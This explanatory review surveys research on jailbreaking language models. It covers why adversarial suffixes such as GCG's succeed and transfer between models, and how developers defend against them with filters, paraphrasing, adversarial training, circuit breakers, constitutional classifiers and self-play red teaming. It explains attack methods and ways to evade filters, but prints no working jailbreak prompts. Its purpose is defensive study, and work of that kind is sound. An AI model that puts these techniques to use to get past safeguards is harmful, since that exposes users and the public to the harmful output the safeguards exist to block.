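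An agreeable opening isn't always enough, though, as Geisler and colleagues' Gemma example showed. A search also may not easily obtain that opening, even when safety training is shallow. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma's chat model both have shallow safety training by Qi and colleagues' measure, yet Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that suffixes made on two other model families had no effect on either.

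The model's internal activations also continue to carry information that a reply is harmful after its opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal became clearer as a harmful reply went on. The researchers also inserted, partway through the reply, the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the signal was much clearer at those tokens than at the tokens of the reply itself. A model may therefore continue a harmful reply even when its activations indicate that the reply is harmful.

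How far into a reply safety training has an effect depends partly on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as much as a standard method did. The difference was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, where shallow training has little effect.

### A direction associated with refusal

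As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls much of the refusal behaviour of several public models. Activations for harmful prompts lie further along it than those for harmless ones. Shifting activations further in this direction made models refuse even harmless requests, so the direction helps to cause refusals.

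Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested how well this direction explains the success of adversarial suffixes. They used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four small public models, then tried every suffix on the other requests. For each pair, they calculated

push = ⟨a(request), v⟩ − ⟨a(request + suffix), v⟩,

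where a stands for the activations at the end of the prompt, v is the refusal direction, and the angle brackets measure how far the activations extend along it. A large push means that the suffix has moved the model away from refusing.

Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to succeed on all four models. With the other measurements held at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other models. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one did very little to predict success.

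One direction doesn't fully explain why some suffixes succeed and others fail. Suffixes also moved the activations in other directions, which made success more likely on two models and less likely on the other two. All the measurements together explained 69% of the variation in success on Qwen2.5 but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

Ball and colleagues also changed the search to favour the push, to test whether it causes success. On Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, but favouring the push too strongly made the suffixes worse than before. This is some evidence of a weak causal effect.

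The refusal direction and shallow alignment are compatible explanations. Ball and colleagues measured the model's state just before it began to reply, while Qi and colleagues studied what happens once it has started.

### Traces of a jailbreak inside the model

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for differences between the activations that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produce inside a model. They reduced the activations from each layer of eight models to a few numbers per prompt and trained a simple classifier on these numbers. The classifier could reliably tell the two kinds of prompt apart, even in early layers.

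It's less clear what the classifier detects. Most of the jailbreaks told the model to play a character or ignore its rules, and such prompts are worded differently from ordinary ones whether or not they work. The classifier also succeeded on base models such as GPT-J, which have no safety training to get past. Kadali and Papalexakis don't claim that the layers with the clearest difference cause the jailbreak. They also didn't test prompts from GCG or PAIR, so prompts found by automated search may not leave the same traces.

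In a further experiment, the researchers made a model skip the layers with the strongest signs of a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts properly. But they chose a version of Llama 3.1 that no longer had its safety mechanisms, and they counted garbled output as a successful defence. The experiment shows that skipping these layers disrupts harmful answers, but not that it restores the model's ability to refuse.

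Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, tried to find which layers contain the weakness. They added small modules to two Llama models so that each could reply from layer 15, 18 or 21 as well as from the last of its 32 layers, then ran GCG against each version. On HarmBench requests, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 was 4% at layer 15, 12% at layers 18 and 21, and 28% at the last layer. On Llama 2, it was already 36% at layer 15 and rose only to 44%. They conclude that the weakness is concentrated in the later layers of Llama 3 but spread throughout Llama 2.

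Lower capability may explain some of this. At layer 15, Llama 3 scored 31% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 62% for the full model, and a model that understands less may be harder to jailbreak. Lower capability can't easily explain the result at layer 18, where the knowledge score was already 61%. A more serious doubt is that Najmuldeen and Mousavi call the original models safety-aligned, but the model names they give are those of Meta's base models. If these had no safety training, we can learn little from the results about where refusals come from.

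### Jailbreaking as alignment in reverse

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, start from the mathematics of training. RLHF adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. An attacker who wants natural-looking prompts has a problem of the same form, but with a reward for harmful replies, as in Hong and colleagues' objective for red teaming. The ideal attacker model, ρ*, is then

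ρ*(q | x) ∝ ρ₀(q | x) · exp(R_unsafe(x, q) / β).

Here x is the request, q is the text the attacker adds, ρ₀ is an ordinary language model, R_unsafe is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal attacker therefore writes like the ordinary model, except that more effective additions are exponentially more likely.

An attacker can approximate this without training anything, by having an ordinary model write N additions to a request and keeping the best. Beetham and colleagues call this inference-time alignment because it happens while the models are running and leaves their weights unchanged. When GPT-2 wrote the additions, the average success rate across six target models was 33% with one addition, 60% with ten and 79% with a hundred. Their main targets were older public models, but the result suggests that jailbreaks for these models are fairly common among ordinary continuations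 of a request and can be found without gradients.

They also prove that a modified measure of the gap between this method and the best possible attacker is at most KL(ρ* ‖ ρ₀) / (N − 1), where ρ* is now that best attacker. The bound shrinks as N increases, but a hundred attempts may still fail to break a model. If only one addition in a million works, a hundred random ones have about a 0.01% chance of including one that works.

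To measure how much protection safety training provides, Beetham and colleagues define a "Safety-Net":

Δ = E_unsafe[R_unsafe] − E_attacked[R_unsafe].

Δ is the reward for harmful replies that a fully unsafe model would earn, minus what the safety-trained model earns after an attacker has optimised it for the same reward. If Δ is small, the attacker has recovered nearly all of the unsafe behaviour. The researchers derive an upper limit on Δ from the difference between the safe and unsafe rewards, and report early experiments in which their measure correlated with attack success. They treat a higher limit as better, but Δ could be far below the limit.

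Beetham and colleagues put the attacker's search and the developer's training into the same equations. This framework describes the problem well, but it doesn't identify particular weaknesses or predict which features of a prompt will make it succeed. Zou and colleagues had already cited a conjecture by Wolf and colleagues that any model will remain open to adversarial prompts if its training makes unwanted behaviour rarer without eliminating it.

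### Why a prompt found on one model works on another

A jailbreak prompt that works on several models must exploit more than a quirk of one model. Zou and colleagues tested for this kind of transfer by developing suffixes on small public models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, then adding them to 388 harmful requests sent to five commercial models from 2023.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
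|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of the suffixes worked. PaLM-2 was also scored more leniently than the other models, because Zou and colleagues checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if even one was harmful. The paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere, including 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

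Searching for longer didn't always help. Over a 500-round search, success against the commercial models rose for the first half and then began to fall, although the loss on the public models never went back up. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffix was overfitting. If so, the early rounds found weaknesses that many models share, and the later ones increasingly exploited peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco.

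Zou and colleagues thought the suffixes transferred so well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's responses and so resembled it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the suffixes also worked on 66.0% of requests with PaLM-2 and 47.9% with Claude 1. The researchers proposed training small models on the responses of other commercial models to see whether suffixes would then transfer better to those models.

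In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a similar experiment with public models. They trained each of three student models on a different teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. After training, jailbreaks that worked on each student transferred better to its teacher, although the student had never seen the teacher respond to a harmful request. This supports the explanation based on Vicuna's training and shows that the students didn't need to copy the teachers' refusals for transfer to improve.

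Angell and colleagues also compared 20 public models in pairs, counting two models as similar if their internal representations grouped the same harmless prompts together. Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between very similar models, though they transferred strongly between some dissimilar ones. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent prompts, not merely a failure of safety training to generalise. But their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that similar representations can explain why a prompt that works on one model also works on another. The similarity doesn't explain why the prompt worked on the first model.

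Shared training data could produce such similarities. Research on image classifiers suggests that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile features, patterns that help them classify images correctly but that tiny changes can disrupt. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a simple model to show why changes to the input should transfer better than changes to the internal numbers. Suppose one network computes

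f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. Another network could represent x as Q⁻¹φ(x) and have weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The Qs cancel, so the networks give the same output for every x, and any change to x affects both equally. But adding δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the change that does most damage to the first network has no effect on the second on average.

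The experimental results are mostly consistent with the proof. Adjusted embeddings that jailbroke one language model rarely worked on another, while text suffixes made on pairs of models that accept images did transfer. But the success rate of a single suffix could range from 0% to 100% of requests across the 14 other models. The proof assumes networks with identical outputs, but real models have learned different responses to many prompts.

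Meade and colleagues found much less transfer than Zou and colleagues had. They tried GCG on 13 public models, making three suffixes for each model or combination of models, and none of the combinations gave consistent transfer. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably between the smaller and larger Llama 2 chat models in either direction. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They judged responses with Llama Guard, which tends to miss harmful ones, so they may have undercounted successes.

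How vulnerable a model was depended heavily on its type of safety training. Models trained with RLHF or a similar preference-based method were very hard to attack. Models that had only learned from sample replies, such as Vicuna, refused many plain requests but were much more vulnerable to suffixes. Zou and colleagues generated all their transferable suffixes using models of this second kind.

Newer tests of suffix transfer mostly involve small models. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a suffix made on Gemma-2-2B worked on that model for 10 of the 22 requests used in the search. It worked for only two of them on Gemma-1.1-2B and none on the larger Gemma-2-9B. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than Qwen2.5 suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Suffixes therefore still transfer between public models, but unevenly. None of these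 studies tested the flagship commercial models of late 2026, and the 2023 results are a poor guide to those models.

### What one prompt can diagnose

A developer who finds a jailbreak needs to know how much to repair. The prompt may point to a broad cause, such as competing objectives, or to a gap in the training data, such as a language missing from the safety examples. It may also be an odd string that only works on one version of one model. The harmful answer looks the same in each case, so the developer has to vary the conditions to tell them apart.

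One way to test what makes a jailbreak work is to change the prompt, as Wei and colleagues did. If removing a feature stops the jailbreak, and adding it to other prompts produces new ones, the feature is probably responsible. An odd string is more likely to fail after a trivial change. Meade and colleagues cite research by Robey and colleagues in which changing individual characters disrupted many attacks.

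Testing a prompt on different requests shows how far the weakness extends. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* makes suffixes with requests from some categories of harm and tests them on requests from others. A prompt that works in every category suggests a general problem with refusal, while one that works only for fraud suggests that the training included too few examples about fraud. Testing on a single request can be misleading, since Ball and colleagues found suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others.

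Repeating the search also matters. When Meade and colleagues used the two Llama 2 chat models together to make three suffixes, two of the three got no harmful responses from either model. A developer who ran the search only once could easily have concluded that the models were safe.

Transfer to other models is evidence of a shared cause, but a prompt that doesn't transfer may still reveal a gap in one model's training. Researchers with access to the weights can check the refusal direction, the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing. If the activations for the plain request extend far along it and those for the jailbreak don't, the prompt has suppressed a signal that the model normally produces. The developer can also train the model to refuse the prompt and see which other jailbreaks stop working. If that prompt stops working but close variations still succeed, the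 model has probably learned to refuse only that string.

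## How are discovered jailbreaks used to make models more robust?

A useful repair stops both the jailbreak a search has found and similar attacks the developer hasn't seen, without making the model refuse many harmless requests or cost much more to run. Some repairs change the model's weights, while others leave the model unchanged and screen its prompts or replies.

### From a finding to a repair

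The developer first has to reproduce the jailbreak, since a reply that looked harmful may have been a rare accident or a judge's mistake. The fault may also lie outside the model. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, paid people to attack Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, one report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. The cause was a software error that more training data wouldn't have fixed. It let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the reply.

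If the model or classifier is at fault, the developer collects similar failures so that the examples represent the technique instead of one wording of it. The developer then adds them to the model's safety training, with refusals as the correct replies, or to a classifier's training data, labelled "harmful". Some attacks are kept out of training to test the result, because success on the training examples could come from memorising them. The developer also has to check that ordinary requests still get answers, since a model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test.

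OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how automated red teaming with reinforcement learning helps the company find and patch ways to exploit an AI agent that uses a web browser before attackers use them. These attacks are prompt injections, but a developer can follow the same steps for jailbreaks.

### Repairing from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested how well a developer could repair a system after seeing only a few attacks. The defence received one or more successful prompts from each of six known kinds of jailbreak, including PAIR. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defence learned from these together with harmless prompts. The researchers tested it on new prompts of the same kinds and on unseen variants of each technique. The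 training and test sets shared no harmful requests.

The best of five defences was a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checked each prompt before the target model received it. After training on one example of each kind of jailbreak, it reduced the average attack success rate on three target models by 99.6% for new prompts of the same kinds and by 93.6% for the altered versions. In another defence, a language model wrote text-matching patterns for a filter. This defence also learned quickly from one example, but it did considerably worse on the altered versions, probably because the patterns captured the wording of an attack more than its method.

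Adding 1,000 imitations of each kind reduced the share of attacks that the fine-tuned classifier let through from 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over both kinds of test. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the imitations reduced the attacks' success rate by about 40%.

The classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, and checking prompts adds little delay to a reply. However, the harmless prompts used to train and test it all came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the low refusal rate, so the classifier might refuse harmless prompts from other sources more often.

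The researchers also prepared the altered attacks in advance, whereas real attackers could study the repaired system and look for weaknesses in the repair itself. Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing a successful attack, and by then the user has the harmful reply. This may be acceptable when doing damage takes many exchanges with the model, but not when one reply can cause serious harm.

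### Screening and rewriting prompts

Some defences need no examples of attacks at all. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested several against GCG. The first makes use of the fact that GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish. For a prompt of n tokens, a language model computes

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

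the average negative log probability of each token given those before it. This is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity, and it is high for improbable text. The filter blocks any prompt above a threshold, which Jain and colleagues set just high enough to admit every plain request in AdvBench.

The filter blocked virtually all of GCG's prompts for five small models. It also blocked about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked each stretch of ten tokens separately. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting so many harmless prompts untenable, and suggest using the filter to choose prompts for further checks.

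An attacker who knows about the filter can change GCG's loss to favour more probable text. When Jain and colleagues tried this, most attacks got past the filter that averaged over the whole prompt, but only about 20% got past the stricter one that checked short stretches. Giving probability more weight soon made the attack no more effective than a plain request. Shorter suffixes got past the stricter filter somewhat more often, at 32% for ten-token suffixes. Filtering takes little computation but offers no protection against attacks in ordinary prose, such as PAIR's.

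The second defence has another model paraphrase each prompt before the target receives it, which usually destroys the suffix. With GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for plain requests. It fell only from 96% to 88% on Alpaca, which complied with 95% of plain harmful requests and so had few refusals for paraphrasing to restore.

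Paraphrasing requires an extra model call for every prompt, and it reduced the quality of replies to harmless instructions by roughly 10% to 15%. The paraphraser can also be attacked. With white-box access to a Llama 2 paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found a prompt that made it reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. They expected this to be much harder without access to the paraphraser's weights.

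### Training against the search itself

Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the model to resist them. It was the strongest known defence for image classifiers, but an attack on an image can take a single gradient computation, while GCG needs thousands of model evaluations. Jain and colleagues therefore trained a small model to refuse human-written attacks collected by Ganguli and colleagues instead. GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time. When they also trained the model to avoid the harmful sample answers, the model began repeating the same words in response to almost every prompt and became unusable.

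Mazeika and colleagues found a way to train against GCG with less computation. GCG took about 20 minutes to make one prompt for a model with 7 billion weights, so they kept a pool of 180 partly finished prompts instead of starting again each time. At each training step, the program took eight prompts from the pool, improved them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then adjusted the model to resist them. It reset a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied.

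If x is the attacking prompt and t is the agreeable opening that GCG is trying to produce, training minimised

−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(refusal | x).

The first term makes the agreeable opening less likely, and the second makes a standard refusal more likely. A third term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

Training took 16 hours on eight graphics processors. GCG then succeeded on only 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, slightly below the 6.5 scored by a similar model without this training. Mazeika and colleagues' main results don't include how often the model refuses harmless requests, which would be useful to know because it has learned to produce one standard refusal.

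Training against GCG improved resistance to every attack in the study, but by much less for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training against several different kinds of attack at once. This would take more compute and would still leave out some attacks.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid this problem by training on harmful replies instead of attacks. Many different prompts can get a model to write instructions for making a weapon, but the model has to perform similar computations each time it writes them. Circuit breakers disrupt these computations, so the reply becomes incoherent or turns into a refusal.

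The researchers used one set of harmful texts, x, and another of ordinary conversations, x′. Let h_old be the original model's activations and h_new those of the model in training. The loss was

c₁ · max(0, cos(h_old(x), h_new(x))) + c₂ · ‖h_old(x′) − h_new(x′)‖.

The first term is smallest when the activations for harmful text no longer point in a direction similar to their original one. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. During training, the weight gradually shifts from the first term to the second.

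Zou and colleagues also removed the harmful requests from some training examples, leaving only the answers, so that the model learned to stop mid-answer even when nothing had triggered a refusal. These examples gave the model practice with harmful replies already under way, and Qi and colleagues had found that normal safety training provides little such practice.

The table gives the attack success rates. "TAP" means prompts made with TAP on another model, and "supplied opening" means that the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

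| Attack | Mistral | Mistral trained against GCG | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| TAP | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Supplied opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Adjusted embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

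Mazeika and colleagues' adversarial training protected Mistral slightly better than circuit breakers did against GCG, the attack used in that training, but far worse against every other attack in the table. Circuit breakers barely affected scores on tests of general ability and didn't increase the computation needed to run the model. But they raised refusals of harmless WildChat prompts from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3.

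Circuit breakers still depend on what the developer includes in training. When Zou and colleagues trained models on single categories of harm, each model was best at blocking harms similar to those in its training set. The attacks in the table weren't used in training, but they also weren't designed to defeat circuit breakers. Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke the method within hours of its release.

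Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model's activations unchanged and training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect harmful activations and stop the reply. On Llama 3, the simplest probe let through an average of 9.0% of attacks across five tests, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers at about the same rate of false refusals. Although weaker in this test, the probe needs very little computation, and Anthropic later used similar probes in its safeguard classifiers.

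### Constitutional classifiers

Sharma and colleagues' constitutional classifiers are separate models that monitor a conversation with Claude. Their training data is generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, the list permits explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone buy restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software then translates, rewords and disguises these examples, and another model adds attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, the developer can change the list and generate new training data.

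One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another estimates, after every token the model generates, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system stops the reply.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their best-known results combine figures from both. For the first, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 per report and estimate that about 183 took an active part, spending roughly 4,700 hours in total. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that drew out answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this version refused about 44% of Claude's normal traffic, which would have made it unusable as a product.

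The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It increased refusals of normal traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The test included techniques the classifiers weren't trained on, some designed specifically to get past classifiers. Nobody repeated the large human test on this version, so Sharma and colleagues didn't show that any single system had both strong resistance to human attackers and a low refusal rate.

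The human test also showed how attackers adapt to a judge. In many of the best reports, attackers had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or had obtained very long answers that happened to match the grading criteria. Sharma and colleagues think the grading was weaker than the classifiers.

### Making the classifiers cheaper

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in these classifiers that arose because each checked only half of the exchange. The prompt classifier checked puzzling prompts without the replies they would lead to, while the reply classifier checked disguised replies without the prompts that gave them their meaning. The researchers replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt. This increased the safeguards' compute use by half.

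They then reduced the compute needed by checking conversations in two stages. A small classifier screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier that uses more compute. The first stage can be overcautious because it only sends conversations for a second check and doesn't refuse them. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations Claude has already computed and turns it into a score. The probe uses thousands of times less compute than even a small separate model.

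Training a probe to judge unfinished replies is awkward, because the labels apply to complete conversations. Two conversations may begin in exactly the same harmless way and diverge only later. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating that beginning as harmless in the conversation that later becomes harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the token at position t a weight of

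wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. The probe can then give the harmless beginning a low score at little cost, and it learns mostly from the passages it finds most suspicious. A confident false alarm also gets a high weight, so training penalises it heavily.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks from people whose conversations they had not used for training. This is stricter than holding back some of each person's attempts, since one attacker's prompts tend to be alike. The probe did almost as well as a small separate classifier. Combining the two worked better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because two classifiers make more similar mistakes.

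The next table compares four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Costs are relative to the older classifiers.

| System | Cost of safeguards | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Share of normal traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
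| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and easy to measure, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average. If discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%, so luck could explain the difference. Some of the questions and payments also changed between tests, and the systems protected different versions of Claude.

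In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final version to answer all eight questions. The two-stage system had also resisted universal jailbreaks in the paid testing programme, but experts outside the programme found some with automated tools and a great deal of effort. Paid testing therefore may not show what the strongest attackers can do.

The final version refused one in 2,000 requests over a month of normal traffic, and some of those refusals may have been correct. But this average is a poor measure of how often scientists are refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and Sharma and colleagues had earlier found a larger increase in refusals for chemistry questions.

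### Training an attacker and a defender together

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that red teaming must keep adapting as attackers and defenders change, and propose using reinforcement learning to do this. If the attacker and defender learn at the same time, each has to respond to the other's latest strategies.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single small Llama model as both attacker and defender, using a method called Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a harmful request as a jailbreak, or a harmless request as something that looks suspicious, and the defender replies. A separate judge decides whether the rewritten request and the reply are harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns a reward for harmless replies, for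 refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward, plus a bonus if its version keeps the original intent. In each role, the model writes out its reasoning before it responds, and this reasoning is hidden from the other role.

Liu and colleagues also prove a result about an idealised version of this game. Suppose that r is the defender's reward, that refusing always earns 0, and that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. Then for every prompt y,

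r(y, the defender's reply to y) ≥ 0.

At equilibrium, the defender must earn at least 0 on average, because otherwise it would do better by always refusing. No prompt can give the defender a negative reward, because the attacker would switch to that prompt and bring the average below 0. The theorem doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge.

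In the table, WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of jailbreaks. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model answered. The models in the third and fourth rows also trained on ordinary conversations, but the model in the last row didn't.

| Model | Success rate, WildJailbreak | Success rate, DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, safety training removed | 99.1% | 93.7% | 99.2% |
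| Meta's normal Llama 3.1 | 67.5% | 53.3% | 98.4% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 43.2% | 45.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 24.0% | 39.6% | 80.6% |
| Self-RedTeam without private reasoning | 6.2% | 4.5% | 47.0% |

The model in the last row looks safest but refuses more than half of the harmless requests. The main version of Self-RedTeam balances safety and helpfulness better, though it still refuses about 19% of them, compared with 11% for the model trained on fixed attacks. Its score for following detailed instructions also fell from 73.8% to 59.2%. Training on fixed attacks caused a similar drop, so self-play probably isn't the cause.

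Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam improved robustness on WildJailbreak by 65.5%, but the baseline was a model trained on fixed attacks without ordinary conversations. Attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time against that model and 24.0% of the time against the one trained with Self-RedTeam. Compared with a model trained on both fixed attacks and ordinary conversations, the reduction was 44% on WildJailbreak and only 12% on DAN. The original requests used in Self-RedTeam's training came from a different part of WildJailbreak, so some of the larger gain may depend on their similarity to the test.

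An attacker trained against a defender that also learned wrote prompts that were 21.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker facing the fixed defender ended up reusing a few successful patterns. It also kept the original intent of only about half the requests, because changing the request was an easier way to win.

### GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues used the same principle on a much larger scale at OpenAI. They built GPT-Red to find prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. It trained with defender models in realistic scenarios involving things like emails, web pages and files. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could change and what counted as a successful attack. The defenders earned a reward for both resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so ignoring everything they read would have been a poor strategy. The training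 used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human contestants on scenarios that hadn't appeared in its training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, and the humans in 13%. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. These tests are good evidence that it had learned more than how to beat the models it trained against.

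GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, so it isn't directly comparable with the contest's 84%, which is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one successful attack. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, a thousand attempts would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one success. The contest also tested indirect injections, where the instructions are hidden in material the agent reads.

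Success rates also vary between kinds of attack, which the average doesn't show. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one class of direct injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues put its success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol at below 10%, a large improvement that could still be far above 0.05%.

A more serious problem is that GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks. OpenAI used held-out scenarios, so GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't have passed just by memorising the ones it trained on. But GPT-Red's attacks may share patterns across scenarios. A model that learned to recognise those patterns would do very well on this test and might still be vulnerable to a person or program that attacked differently. Mazeika and colleagues' model had shown this weakness on a smaller scale, with strong resistance to GCG and much less to PAIR.

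OpenAI has some evidence that the improvement is broader. On its hardest benchmark for direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best released model from four months earlier. Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected and that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests. They checked for such refusals with OpenAI's own tests, but their announcement gives no refusal rates, so outsiders can't compare the gain in robustness with any increase in refusals, as they can for Anthropic's classifiers. Testing GPT-5.6 with an attacker that had no part in its training would be more informative, as would continuing to train GPT-Red against the finished model to see how far its success rate recovers.

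## Does surviving an automated search show that a model is safe?

No search can show that a system has no jailbreaks, although some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest systems have had few failures in long searches. A search that finds no jailbreak shows only that it didn't find one within its budget. Finding even one does prove that the system has a weakness, provided the judge was right about the response.

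### How much a failed search is worth

If a program makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, we can be about 95% confident that each attempt has less than a 0.3% chance of success. If the true rate is just below that limit, an attacker who makes another thousand attempts still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit applies only to the kind of prompt the program writes. If the program only adds suffixes to requests, its failure is no evidence that the model resists role-play or conversations that lead up to a request gradually.

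A failed search is stronger evidence of safety if the search usually finds weaknesses that exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a model has a jailbreak. When Carlini and colleagues tried the ARCA search on problems with known solutions, it solved 11% of them. If a search with that success rate finds no jailbreak, the developer's estimate should fall only to 89%. If a search that finds 90% of existing weaknesses fails, the estimate should fall to 47%. Developers rarely know the success rate of a real attack, because nobody has a complete list of a model's jailbreaks.

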